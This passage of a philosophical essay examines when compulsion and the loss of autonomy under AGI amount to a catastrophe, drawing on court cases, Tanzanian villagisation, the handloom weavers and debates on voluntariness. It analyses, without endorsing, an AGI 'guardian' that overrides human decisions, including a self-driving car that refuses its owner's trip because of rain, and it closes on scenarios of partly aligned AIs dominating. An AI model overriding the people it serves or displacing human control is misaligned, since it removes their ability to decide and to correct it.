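1. People have free will and autonomy, and no reward can adequately compensate for losing them.
2. AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks.
3. People will hand over more and more decisions, until it seems illogical to decide for themselves and get worse results.
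4. Institutions will come to prefer the AGI's decisions and will resist human ones.

Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over the affairs of someone it considers unable to manage them. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021 and toured the world during that time. An AGI might put all of humanity in her position, for our own good. In one of Krook's examples, a self-driving car programmed to prevent harm refuses to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party because it is raining.

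He also expects people to lose the ability to decide for themselves. As evidence he cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Microsoft researchers and colleagues, in which people who had more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. The survey relies on workers' own reports of how hard they thought about particular tasks, so it can't show that they were permanently losing an ability.

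The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which Krook defends with the example of the "happy slave". Slave owners in the American South claimed that their slaves were content, and Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. Douglass's testimony refutes the slave owners' claim, but it isn't evidence about people who really are content to let a machine run their lives. Krook replies that nobody deprived of freedom can be truly happy, but a critic could fairly say that this assumes what he needs to prove.

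Taking good advice is also different from being compelled. A patient who always follows her doctor's recommendations can still ignore the next one. Compulsion begins at Krook's fourth step, for example if a bank stops lending to anyone who has overruled the AGI's financial plan. The loss of control becomes permanent only if people can no longer reverse it. Spears recovered control of her life after 13 years because she could still speak in court and a judge could still end the arrangement. If nobody on Earth could recover control, Krook's scenario would resemble the life in prison that Bostrom gives as an example of a terminal outcome, and calling it a catastrophe would be reasonable. That conclusion applies to permanently losing control over nearly everything, which is much worse than most things governments force people to do.

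### What states already compel

Compulsion alone does not make a society catastrophic. Denmark is not a catastrophe, yet its government collects more than 40% of national income in tax, compared with an average of about a third in rich countries. Nearly every country also requires children to get some schooling.

States also compel people to do things with their bodies. The leading American case is *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1905. In February 1902, with smallpox spreading in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the board of health ordered all inhabitants who had not been successfully vaccinated since March 1897 to get vaccinated. Vaccination was free, and state law set a penalty of five dollars, less than $200 today, for adults who refused. Jacobson refused, saying that vaccination had caused him great suffering as a child and that he had seen a similar result in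 his son. The trial court excluded his evidence about the dangers of vaccination. The jury convicted him, and the court sentenced him to pay the five dollars and to stay in custody until he did.

The justices upheld the law by seven votes to two, according to *The Legacy of Jacobson v Massachusetts* (2005), an article in the *American Journal of Public Health*. Justice Harlan wrote for the majority that the Constitution does not free each person from restraint at all times. If a minority could defy the board of health, he reasoned, every individual could, and one person's views would outweigh the safety of a whole town. Requiring everyone's voluntary consent raises the same difficulty. He compared vaccination with quarantine, in which the authorities may hold a healthy passenger because her ship had yellow fever on board, and with conscription, which can get a man killed.

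The US Supreme Court also set limits. A health law must have a "real or substantial relation" to protecting health, and must not plainly invade constitutional rights. Officials must not act arbitrarily or go far beyond what public safety reasonably requires. Courts can protect an adult whose health makes vaccination dangerous, but Jacobson had not offered to prove that he was unfit for vaccination at the time of the order. He could be fined for refusing, but his own lawyers told the court that no state vaccinated people by force.

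These limits depended on the judges who applied them. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the same court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom the state had labelled feeble-minded. Justice Holmes cited *Jacobson* as his precedent, though that decision, 22 years earlier, had upheld only a five-dollar fine. Over the century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under similar laws.

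The familiarity of taxes and vaccination does not prove them harmless, since slavery was familiar for thousands of years. In *Better Futures*, an essay series partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) argues that most people since the invention of farming have lived amid moral catastrophes that were often not obvious at the time, even to the victims. But a catastrophe in the sense used here also has to destroy humanity's prospects. Countries that require taxes, schooling and vaccination have mostly become healthier, richer and freer, so it is hard to argue that these requirements have destroyed those prospects.

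### Who controls the force

Philip Pettit offers an explanation of why some kinds of compulsion seem much worse than others. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that a person is unfree when someone else has the power to interfere in her life as he pleases, even if he never uses it. He called this domination. A slave with a kindly master may go years without a harsh order, but she has to keep him in a good mood because he could give one tomorrow.

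There can also be interference without domination. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit described a man who wants to drink less and gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard, telling her to return it only at 24 hours' notice. When he asks for the key that evening and she refuses, she is interfering with him, but on his own terms. Pettit thought laws could work similarly if citizens share equally in controlling the government and can contest what it does. A taxpayer in such a country still has less money to spend, but no one dominates her. Pettit's rough test is whether she could regard an unwelcome law as just bad luck rather than a sign that somebody has power over people like her.

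By this standard, the AGI in Krook's example dominates people even if it always treats them kindly, unless they can overrule it or switch it off. Cambridge did not clearly dominate Jacobson when it ordered vaccination, since he could take his case to the US Supreme Court. Carrie Buck's case also reached that court, but the state had already confined her to an institution, and her appointed lawyer was a friend of the institution who put up little resistance.

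One objection is that a single citizen's share of control is tiny. The man can ask for his key back tomorrow, but a voter in a country of 70 million can do almost nothing alone, and a member of a permanent minority may lose every vote of her life. Pettit relies on courts, appeals and protest to make up for this, but they work only for people with some standing in the system. If an American company builds an AGI that transforms farming in Kenya, Kenyan farmers have no vote in the United States and probably no case in its courts.

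Getting rid of central power would not solve the problem. The blog No Set Gauge argues that a society that gives everyone a sphere of freedom needs a central force to protect those spheres, and that everyone who wants power will then try to capture that force. Without it, someone may win enough power through free competition to violate other people's boundaries. The blog gives democracy as an example of a partial solution, because it allows a government strong enough to prevent anarchy but lets people remove that government.

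### Tanzania's planned villages

Forced change can affect a large part of a nation and do great harm without being a catastrophe in the sense used here. In 1967, Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, began encouraging farmers to move into cooperative villages and promised that nobody would have to. By 1973 only about two million people had joined. That November he announced that living in a village was now compulsory and gave the country until the end of 1976 to comply.

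James Scott estimates in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that at least five million of the country's roughly 16 million people were moved. Officials and militia loaded families onto lorries, and in some places burned their houses so they could not go back. Planners often put the new villages along roads, where the government could reach them easily, and paid little attention to soil or water. Scott reports that about 60% of the villages were on dry land unsuited to permanent farming, so many people had to walk far to reach usable fields. Food production fell and the government had to import large amounts of grain, though drought and high oil prices also contributed.

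The government built schools, clinics and wells in many villages too. According to official figures, primary school enrolment rose from about a third of the relevant age group in 1970 to about nine in ten by 1980. Living close together made that easier, but the government didn't need to burn people's houses to build schools.

Enforcement weakened in the following years, many families gradually moved back towards their old land, and Nyerere left office in 1985. The country's population has roughly quadrupled since the campaign, and its people are healthier. Tanzania as a whole recovered, but that does nothing to compensate an old woman who lost her house in 1974 and died in the new village two years later.

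The Tanzanian state's weakness may also have mattered. It could not watch everyone, so people could slip away or quietly ignore instructions about what to plant. Soviet officials in the early 1930s had far more control over the countryside, and their collectivisation of farms ended in a famine that killed millions. A state with AGI could presumably track every household that moved and every field it planted, so Tanzania's experience may be a poor guide to what would happen if such a state tried the same thing.

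### A test with five parts

These cases suggest five questions about any compelled change. How much of a person's life does it take away? How many people does it affect? Can it be undone? Can the people affected hold those in charge accountable? And can someone who can't bear it get out?

A change is catastrophic only if the harm to each person is severe, falls on most of humanity, and lasts. If any of these conditions is missing, the change may still be a terrible wrong, but humanity keeps most of its prospects. Everyone in Britain has to drive on the left for life, which does nobody much harm. A secret prison can destroy a hundred lives without ending everyone else's hopes. Accountability and exit make lasting harm less likely, because they make it more likely that people can correct a mistake before it becomes permanent. They also affect how wrong the change is, as Pettit's distinction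 suggests.

The table applies the five questions to the ban on a home machine that could make a plague, to Tanzania's villages, to Krook's guardian, and to a government that alters everyone's brain so that people stop objecting to what it does.

| | Harm to each person | Number affected | Can it be undone? | Accountability | Exit | Catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the plague machine | Small for most | Everyone, though few want one | Yes, by repeal | Voters and courts, in a democracy | None | No |
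| Tanzania's villages | Loss of home, land and neighbours | Five million | Partly, and it was | Very little | Some slipped away | No |
| AGI guardian | Loss of most serious decisions | Everyone | Not if people lose the ability to decide | None | None | Yes, if it is irreversible |
| Forced alteration of minds | Loss of the ability to object | Everyone | Probably not | None | None | Yes |

The ban on the plague machine has to bind everyone, so it offers no exit. A rule can therefore lack an exit without being catastrophic, or even unjust. But enforcing the ban might require lasting surveillance, which would have to be judged separately by the same five questions.

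The guardian is the hardest case to judge because the answer depends on whether people who have let machines decide for two generations could learn to decide again, which nobody knows yet. Someone who thinks they could learn within a few years should regard the guardian as a long, bad episode, while someone who thinks they could not should agree with Krook.

Forced alteration of minds is different because afterwards everyone would say they were happy with the arrangement, which removes the evidence that anything is wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a milder version, in which people engineer their own and their children's preferences so that they are very satisfied with circumstances far worse than they could have had. Someone who thinks well-being is getting what you want might conclude that the altered people are doing well. Mill and Raz would not, because the altered people have lost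 the ability to shape their lives. Treating someone's psychosis under a court order also changes a mind without consent, but if it works, it restores some of that ability.

The five questions aren't weighted, so they can't settle close cases. Compulsion that doesn't count as a catastrophe under this test can still be indefensible, as Carrie Buck's sterilisation was.

### How much a future can lose without a catastrophe

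A future can avoid catastrophe and still be far worse than it might have been. MacAskill and Moorhouse rate futures on a scale where extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, scores 1. They score any other future by finding an equally good gamble between those two. If you think a future is as good as a 70% chance of the best feasible future and a 30% chance of extinction, it scores 0.7. They call a future "mostly-great" if it scores more than 0.5 and a "eutopia" if it scores more than 0.9.

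They then describe a future they call a common-sense utopia. At any time, a hundred billion wonderfully happy people live on Earth or beyond it. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and can choose among many groups and cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Even this future includes some compulsion, since somebody has to stop people who want to harm others, but few readers would think that makes it worse.

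MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless doubt that a common-sense utopia would be mostly great, because a single large, unnoticed flaw could remove much of its value. Society might be broadly liberal and still ban the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural. It might be full of "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy. Or it might allow terrible suffering to continue out of respect for autonomy, so they think a society could also go wrong by interfering too little in people's lives.

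To show how one flaw could matter so much, they suggest that the value of a future might be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.021 because one of them is 0.03. When they draw five factors at random between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the expected product is about 0.03.

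The harm from compulsion therefore depends heavily on how the factors combine. Suppose a future has four equally important factors (happiness, autonomy, diversity and security), all at 1, and compulsion cuts autonomy to 0.5 but changes nothing else.

| How the factors combine | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| Value is the average of the four | 1 | 0.875 |
| Value is the product of the four | 1 | 0.5 |
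| Average, but worth nothing if autonomy is below 0.4 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Average, but worth nothing if autonomy is below 0.6 | 1 | 0 |

If the values add, the future loses an eighth of its value and is still mostly great. If they multiply, it loses half, and since no factor can exceed 1, no increase in happiness can make up for the loss. If the future instead needs a minimum level of autonomy, the result depends on where that minimum is. Krook claims that no reward can compensate for lost autonomy, which amounts to setting a minimum, but he does not say how much autonomy people need to keep.

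On the multiplying view, compulsion also destroys more value the better the future otherwise is. If happiness, diversity and security are each at 0.8, cutting autonomy from 1 to 0.5 lowers the average from 0.85 to 0.725, a loss of 0.125 as before. The product still halves, from 0.512 to 0.256, but the loss is about half as large as it was in the perfect future.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a comparison to individual lives to support multiplying the factors. Someone with good health, money and friends who also has severe depression may be much closer to an average life than to the best ones. That seems right for depression, but it does not show that autonomy works the same way, and they present the product only as a toy model. Small changes to the formula can also change the result a lot. If value is the fourth root of the product, which still falls to zero when any factor does, halving autonomy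 leaves 84% of the value instead of 50%.

All these formulas also average over people, which can hide severe losses to a minority. Suppose compulsion takes away all the autonomy of 1% of the population and none of anyone else's. Average autonomy is then 0.99, and the value of the future is at least 0.99 whether the factors add or multiply. In a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion people, that 1% is a billion people with no say in their own lives. Applying the minimum to each person separately would count each of those billion cases as a failure, which is closer to what Nozick wanted rights to do.

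Halving people's autonomy causes a near-total loss of value only if some minimum level of autonomy is necessary and people fall below it. MacAskill reserves the term "existential catastrophe" for near-total losses. But he argues that smaller losses deserve about as much attention as the risk of extinction, because a future half as good as it could have been is an enormous loss.

### Compulsion on the way to something better

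Since nobody knows what the best future looks like, it may be more useful to ask whether a society is in a good position to find out. MacAskill calls such a society a "viatopia" in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought. A teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do can still get a good education, and humanity could likewise aim for conditions that help whatever it later decides to do. MacAskill's provisional list of such conditions includes material abundance, the ability to avoid war, very low risk of catastrophe, and keeping many futures possible.

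More precisely, a viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. Count that future as worth 1, and suppose a society bans a dangerous technology for 20 years, which gives it a 70% chance of a future worth 0.9 and a 30% chance of one worth 0.1. Its expected value is 0.66, so it qualifies. Another society bans nothing and has a 40% chance of the better future, and otherwise gets the worse one. Its expected value is 0.42, so it does not qualify. These probabilities are invented, and someone who thinks bans usually lead to tyranny would reverse them. But they show that whether a society compels people does not by itself determine whether it is a viatopia.

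The means can still matter. Forethought defines an outcome to include the whole history of a society, so one could hold that a future can't be near-best if a dictator seized power to bring it about, even if he then used that power kindly. MacAskill and Moorhouse also set aside the possibility that people with the right moral views might get their way by force, because they see no reason to expect those people to win.

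A rule that people can repeal fits more easily with keeping options open than a permanent one. But MacAskill also wants the institutions of a viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, and protecting them will sometimes mean stopping people who sincerely want something else. No Set Gauge makes a similar point about freedom. Making certain rights inviolable forever also locks in one generation's choices, and technology can change what those rights allow. For example, if computers could one day run minds that suffer, a permanent right to own as much computing power as one can afford and use it in private would protect people who torture those minds, even though that right seems harmless today.

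## Losing work and services without being ordered to change

Tanzania's president and Cambridge's board of health changed people's lives by giving orders. But a person can also lose her way of life without an order, when her customers find something cheaper or the services she depends on stop dealing with people like her.

### How a trade disappears

In an invented example, a woman translates contracts from Portuguese into English at two pages an hour, and AI can translate a page, including a check for errors, for £3. To match that price, she would have to work for £6 an hour. The same thing could happen in any trade where AI does the work as well as a person.

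1. Clients have little reason to pay her more than £3 a page, so her earnings fall towards £6 an hour. Only clients who particularly want a human translator will pay more.
2. Most translators can't live on that, so they retire early or look for other work.
3. Fewer students apply for translation degrees, and universities close the courses.
4. The remaining translators grow old and nobody has the training to replace them. Eventually even a client who would pay £50 a page can't find one.

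If the AI's price falls to 10p a page, the translator's earnings fall towards 20p an hour. In the past she could have retrained for work that machines couldn't do. AGI can by definition do nearly all intellectual work, so the price of AI would probably limit her pay in most other desk jobs too.

Automation may also reach the jobs people like. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares how exposed 417 occupations are to automation with how satisfying and meaningful workers find them. Under estimates from 2013, the most exposed jobs tended to be less satisfying. Under estimates from 2023, which account for large language models, this pattern weakens or even reverses, and teachers and therapists are among those exposed. Exposure means that AI could do some of a job's tasks, which doesn't show that employers will replace the people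 who do them.

### When the counter closes

The translator may also have to change how she lives as a customer. Suppose a bank spends £200,000 a year on staffed counters in her county, and 10,000 people use them, or £20 per user. Most of them switch to the bank's AI assistant because it is quicker. When 1,000 are left, the counters cost £200 per user and the bank closes them. Nobody who switched meant to take the counters away from the others, but the last 1,000 must now use the assistant or manage without a bank account. Shops and government offices could close their counters for the same reason.

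Ivan Illich, a critic of industrial society, called this kind of dominance a "radical monopoly" in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973). A company that sells all the cola in a country has an ordinary monopoly, and a thirsty person can still drink water. A radical monopoly exists when one type of product becomes the only practical way to meet a need. Illich's example was the car in Los Angeles, where roads and distances made walking impractical, whichever company made the cars. Competition between AI companies would not help the bank's last 1,000 counter users, because it would give them a choice of AI assistants but not a clerk.

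Illich preferred tools that people can control themselves, which he called convivial. O'Neill and colleagues apply this idea to AI, favouring specialised tools that people use over agents that decide for them. That would help people who want to use AI without handing over their decisions, but not someone who wants to avoid AI altogether. Her bank could still close its counters and offer her an AI tool instead, even if the tool did exactly what she told it to.

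In *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, Kane (2026) describes a similar problem with personal data. Someone can turn off location tracking on social media, but ride-hailing apps will still track her, and if she gives up her smartphone she may lose touch with her community. Kane thinks people can still resist, and gives the examples of phone-free gatherings and Californian drivers who have organised against self-driving cars. Friends can hold a phone-free evening on their own, but the drivers need passengers who prefer them or a law that protects them.

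### The handloom weavers

Britain's handloom weavers lost their trade mostly without being ordered to give it up. In the late eighteenth century many of them wove cotton at home in Lancashire and chose their own hours. According to the historian Eric Hobsbawm, their average weekly wage in Bolton fell from 33 shillings in 1795 to 14 shillings in 1815 and 5 shillings and sixpence around 1830. Prices were broadly similar in 1795 and 1830, so the weavers had lost roughly five-sixths of their buying power.

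The table gives approximate numbers of cotton handloom weavers, following the statistician George Henry Wood's estimates, beside the number of power looms in Britain.

| Around | Handloom weavers | Power looms |
|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,000 |
| 1830 | 240,000 | 55,000 |
| 1850 | 43,000 | 250,000 |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 |

Wages first fell because plain weaving was easy to learn and newcomers crowded into the trade, not because of machines. Bolton's weavers had lost more than half their pay by 1815, when Britain had only a few thousand power looms. Once factories could produce cloth cheaply, they kept handloom pay from recovering. The number of weavers stayed high for years after their wages collapsed, which suggests that people will stay in a failing trade for a long time if they have few alternatives.

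Historians disagree about how badly the weavers fared. E. P. Thompson emphasised their poverty and their hatred of factory discipline, which took away their control over their own time. Duncan Bythell argued that many weavers, especially the young, moved fairly quickly into other work, and that misery lasted longest among older men and in places with few factories. Bythell's account offers limited comfort about AGI, because the weavers' children could get jobs in the mills that had ruined their parents, and AGI may not create similar jobs.

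Nobody ordered the weavers to stop weaving. Mill owners displaced them by selling cheaper cloth, but the state used force to protect the machines. In April 1826, crowds in Lancashire broke about 1,000 power looms in a few days, and soldiers shot several people dead. Parliament also rejected minimum wage bills for weavers in 1808 and 1835.

### Whether this is compulsion

Nozick would say that the weavers gave up their trade voluntarily, provided that the mill owners and their customers acted within their rights. He illustrated the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* with 26 men and 26 women who all want to marry. Everyone agrees on how to rank the men, from A to Z, and the women, from A′ to Z′. A marries A′. B would have preferred A′, but she chose A, so he marries B′, and so on down the alphabet. Z is left to marry Z′ or stay single. He may dislike both options, but the other 50 people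 only decided whom to marry, which they had a right to do. Nozick concluded that Z marries voluntarily, and that a worker who must take a bad job or starve may also choose voluntarily.

In the same book Nozick thinks that someone who goes to one cinema rather than the one next door need not justify this to the owners. A government that treats citizens differently should explain why, but in a market there is "no one doing the treating", only many people spending their own money. The translator's clients likewise owe her no explanation.

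The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied in 1977 with a story about two fields. A villager has a right of way across a farmer's land and uses it regularly, until the farmer illegally puts up a fence she can't climb and she has to walk round. In another village, the farmer has only tolerated a woman crossing his land. He puts up the same fence, for good reasons and within his rights, and she has to walk round too. The farmer's rights affect whether she has grounds for complaint, but she is no less forced to take the longer route. In *Freedom, Force and Choice*, Olsaretti (1998) also argues against defining voluntariness by rights, and thinks this definition underlies the libertarian case for unregulated markets. Wysocki (2020), in *Problems With the Notion of Freedom and Voluntariness in Right Libertarianism*, argues that a purely rights-based idea of voluntariness can't by itself justify gifts,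 bequests and trade.

Cohen's reply seems right about the word "forced", but it doesn't show that the farmer must take down the fence or that clients must keep paying a translator.

In 1983 Cohen described another way workers can be unfree. He imagined ten people in a locked room with one key. Any of them can use it to leave, but the door will let only one person out. Each is free to leave as long as the others stay, but they are not free to leave together. Cohen thought workers were in a similar position, because any one of them might save up and open a shop, but most could not. So even if one especially good translator still has clients, that does not show that translators as a group are free to keep their work.

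Olsaretti defines a choice as non-voluntary if the person makes it because she believes she has no acceptable alternative. *The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn 2008) recounts two of her examples. Daisy wants to leave a city in the desert, but stays because she would die on the journey. Nobody prevents her from leaving, so she is free to go, but she stays non-voluntarily. Wendy lives in a city with an impassable fence around it. She is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because she likes it there.

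Two weavers could therefore enter the same mill for the same wage, one voluntarily and one not. The first would have preferred regular factory hours even if handloom weaving still paid well, while the second has hungry children and no other way to earn. A survey that only counted job changes would not show this difference.

A false belief can also make a choice non-voluntary. In one of Colburn's cases, a bank manager opens the safe because she thinks the robber's gun is loaded. Her choice is non-voluntary even though the gun is empty. By the same reasoning, a translator does not act voluntarily if she takes a job she hates because she wrongly believes there is no other work. Someone who persuaded her of that would have made her choice non-voluntary, even though her other options remained.

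Colburn also argues that an alternative should count as unacceptable only if it would seriously harm the person, or others whose well-being she treats as her own. Otherwise a man who saves a drowning baby would act non-voluntarily, since letting the baby die is morally unacceptable. In a reply also titled *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Olsaretti accepted his point about beliefs but argued that the moral character of an option can matter as well. If a clerk's religion forbids her to take instructions from a machine, every available job has a machine as supervisor, and she stays at home, Olsaretti could say she does so non-voluntarily, while Colburn could say that only if the jobs would also harm her.

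Olsaretti concludes that people who value voluntary choice should support regulation and a safety net, so that everyone has acceptable options. *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* (Bornschein 2022) replies that a safety net needs taxes, which the state collects by threatening penalties. It adds that if the law refused to enforce contracts people made because they lacked alternatives, very poor people could hardly make binding agreements, even with each other. Both points count against treating every non-voluntary choice as an injustice. But we can still use Olsaretti's definition to identify who is under pressure, and then ask separately whose burden is worse. For example, a tax that makes a wealthy shareholder give up his second yacht is easier to defend than letting a translator go hungry.

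### With an income but no occupation

Suppose the translator receives £30,000 a year for life, whether or not she works. On Nozick's view, she left her trade voluntarily with or without this income. He would object to taxing other people to pay her.

The income adds another door to Cohen's locked room, because everyone who gets it can stop working for wages at the same time. But it does not bring back their trades. If demand for human translators supports only 100 jobs, and 5,000 people want them, any one of those people might get a job, but 4,900 can't.

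On Olsaretti's test, a translator with an income who takes a dull job does so voluntarily, because she could have lived decently without the job. The answer would be less clear if well-being required useful work as well as food, housing and medicine. The test also applies only to choices. She did not choose for her profession to disappear, and she can have lost the option she wanted most even if many acceptable ones remain.

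A guaranteed income would therefore remove most of the compulsion caused by job loss, at least if compulsion means taking away every acceptable alternative. It would remove less of the compulsion caused by a radical monopoly, because even with £30,000 a year she can pay for a human bank clerk only if some bank still employs one.

### How people fare when they stop working

In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, Chan, Bales and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) reviewed research on people who already live without ordinary jobs or don't need them. They covered unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners, spouses who depend on a partner's income, and citizens of Gulf states with well-paid government jobs. They collected no new data, and chose studies partly by judgement rather than by a fixed procedure.

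Losing a job does more harm than the lost pay can explain. When Danish workplaces closed, the people who lost their jobs were 79% more likely to die in the year they lost them, and still 11% more likely 20 years later. These are relative increases, so if 3 in 1,000 would otherwise have died in a year, 79% more would be about 5 in 1,000. Denmark has a strong welfare state, so generous benefits evidently don't prevent all the harm.

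Retirees do much better. In large American surveys, more than 90% are satisfied with their lives. One study that followed people through retirement found that about 70% changed little, 25% got worse and then recovered, and 5% improved. It included only people who survived for about eight years or more, which may make retirement look better than it is.

Chan and colleagues think that choice explains much of the difference between retirees and the unemployed. Between 20% and 30% of retirees say they were forced out, for example by illness or layoffs. Those forced out report worse physical and mental well-being than people who retired by choice, even after researchers adjust for health and income. The review gives no figure for this gap. Ill health pushes many people out of work, so it may still explain part of the gap despite the adjustments.

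Unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age and officially retired, though their incomes and daily routines hardly changed. A wider European study found 23% less depression after people passed the early retirement age. These people still had no jobs, but mainly, others no longer expected them to work. Some of the harm from unemployment seems to come from this expectation, and might shrink if AGI left nearly everyone without a job. A British study supports this, finding that unemployment hurt people less when their partners or neighbours were also out of work. However, job loss increased deaths more where local unemployment was high.

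Money alone doesn't make most people give up work. In several studies, between 85% and 89% of American and Swedish lottery winners kept working, though many of the Swedish winners took unpaid leave or reduced their hours. But the winners' jobs still existed, and most people who become unemployed in an ordinary downturn can hope to find similar work again. Evidence from both groups may therefore understate the effect of losing an occupation for good.

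### What an efficient market can leave out

By the first welfare theorem, a general result in economics in favour of markets, a market outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. This holds if everything people care about has a price, no buyer or seller is big enough to influence prices, and everyone would always like a little more of something.

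To prove this, suppose a rearrangement made one person better off and nobody worse off. She must be getting something she couldn't have afforded, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else must be getting things that cost at least as much as what they had before. At market prices, the new arrangement would then be worth more than anything the economy could produce. That is impossible, because competing firms already produce the most valuable output they can at those prices.

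The translator can lose her livelihood in an economy that meets every condition of the theorem. The outcome counts as efficient because restoring her old income would make her clients or taxpayers worse off. An outcome can be efficient in this sense even if the loss is unfair or she never agreed to it.

*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) revises the theorem so that welfare depends on autonomy as well as goods, adding people's rights over their own choices and the institutions under which they choose. The efficiency result still holds if each right that matters to people is priced, assigned to someone, or protected by the institutions. Any manipulation of people's wants by AI must also be compensated or regulated, and buyers must be able to verify what they are getting.

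The outcome also depends on how closely AI assistants that choose for people match what those people want. If an assistant's goals differ slightly from its owner's, the market can work smoothly and still serve her badly. Perrier shows that, in well-behaved cases, her loss is at most twice the assistant's largest error in valuing what she could buy. For example, if the assistant scores purchases from 0 to 100 and is never wrong by more than 5 points, it could overrate what it buys by 5 and underrate the best option by 5, so she would lose at most 10 points. That limit is reassuring for groceries, but less so if every bank and doctor's surgery requires her to use an assistant with large errors.

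Perrier's revised theorem also applies to the closed bank counter. If people care about being able to deal with a human, and that right has neither a price nor any protection, the theorem no longer guarantees that the market outcome is efficient. But it only compares outcomes under the same institutions, and Perrier notes that an outcome that is efficient under one set of institutions may be worse than what another set would allow. Economists therefore can't use the theorem to decide whether the law should guarantee a human clerk.

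### Remedies and who pays for them

| Remedy | What it restores | What people may still lose | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed income | The ability to refuse a bad job | The occupation, and services that have closed | Taxpayers, perhaps mainly the owners of AI |
| Guaranteed job | Routine, status and perhaps purpose | The particular occupation they wanted | Taxpayers |
| Slower adoption | Time to finish a career or prepare for another | The occupation, for the next generation | Customers who wait for cheaper or better services |
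| A duty to keep human-run services | A way to live without using AI directly | Most jobs outside those services | The company's other customers or its owners |

A guaranteed income does most to prevent hardship, but it leaves people dependent on whoever pays it. Chan and colleagues report that when women divorce after 50, their standard of living falls by 45% on average, compared with 21% for men, partly because many of the women gave up paid work to raise children. Gulf governments often responded with repression when people protested against subsidy cuts. People who live on an AI-funded income would also have no work to withhold in a strike. Giving them shares in AI companies could make the income harder to take away, as long as the law still protected those shares.

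O'Neill and colleagues worry that a basic income would leave people without meaning, and suggest using the gains from AI to pay for socially valuable jobs instead. Chan and colleagues cite encouraging evidence from the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young American men on environmental projects during the Depression. Taking part added about a year to their lives and 4.6% to their lifetime earnings. But the country needed people to do that work. A man planting trees may find it harder to feel useful if the robot beside him could plant them faster, like the human staff in Critch and Tsimerman's story who know that robots could do their jobs.

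AI adoption would have to be very slow to spare everyone now in a trade. If careers last 40 years and workers are evenly spread by age, retirement alone reduces a trade by half in 20 years. Handloom weaving shrank faster than that, by 82% between 1830 and 1850. A government that wanted every translator to be able to work until retirement would have to protect the trade for about 40 years, while clients paid more than they needed to. The same delay would be harder to defend for cancer diagnosis. It would also require ordering companies not to use AI they already had.

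A duty to keep human-run services can cost each person little when many people share the expense. If the bank has a million customers, keeping its £200,000 counters open costs each of them 20p a year. Britain already has a limited duty like this. Since September 2024, its financial regulator has required the largest banks to assess whether people can still get cash locally when a branch closes, and to fill significant gaps. Similar duties could cover welfare offices and clinics, which people can't easily go without.

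The law would also have to specify what the human does. If it only required a staffed counter, a lender could comply by employing a clerk who reads out an AI's loan decisions and has no power to change them. The clerk would help customers who can't use the software, but not those who want a person to decide.

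## Competition and the enforcement of limits

A law that keeps bank counters open works only while a government can make banks obey it. Governments could lose that power if a small part of the economy, run by AI, grew so much faster than the rest that it came to own nearly everything. Without limits on how fast anyone can expand, people who stay as they are may be squeezed out. A law could set such limits, but anyone strong enough to enforce it against the most powerful companies and AI systems could also use that strength for other purposes.

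### Slow growers and fast growers

Suppose one group owns 1% of the world's resources, and its holdings grow at a continuous rate of 10% a year while everyone else's grow at 2%. After t years the group owns e^(0.08t)/99 times as much as everyone else together. The two holdings are equal when e^(0.08t) = 99, so t = ln 99 ÷ 0.08, or about 57 years.

| Years | The group's share | Everyone else's resources, compared with the start |
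|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 20 | 5% | 1.5 times |
| 40 | 20% | 2.2 times |
| 57 | 50% | 3.2 times |
| 80 | 86% | 5 times |
| 100 | 97% | 7.4 times |

The difference in growth rates matters much more than the group's starting size. If the group began with a millionth of the world's resources, it would need about 173 years to reach half, only three times as long. A group that started with 1% and grew at 50% a year would own half in less than ten years.

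After a century, the slow growers in this example are seven times richer than they were, and nobody has taken anything from anyone. But they are outbid for things whose supply can't grow, such as land. If everyone spends the same fraction of their resources on land, its price rises in proportion to the world's total resources, which grow about 228-fold over the century. The slow growers could then afford only about 3% of the land. A farmer who owned her fields could refuse to sell, but one who rented would probably have to leave, even if nobody ordered her to.

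Growth at 10% for a century would multiply the group's holdings by about 22,000, and the group might run out of materials long before then. A government could also tax away the difference in growth rates, if it were still strong enough to collect the tax.

### Why a gentle start might not last

Raymond Arnold (2025), in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, argues that competition of this kind would end badly for people even if AI developed smoothly. "Takeoff" here means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. His essay, on the forum LessWrong, addresses people who expect business to carry on much as usual, only faster. He grants them several optimistic assumptions and adds some limits:

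1. Governments can't agree to halt AI worldwide or to control its takeoff together.
2. Superintelligent AIs are moderately likely to be somewhat nice.
3. Experiments on AIs near the human level tell developers a good deal about slightly smarter ones.
4. People control the early superhuman AIs well enough to build defences with them, which detect and stop any AI that tries to improve itself explosively.
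5. Nobody fully solves alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably do what people want, before groups of powerful and only partly aligned AIs dominate the solar system.

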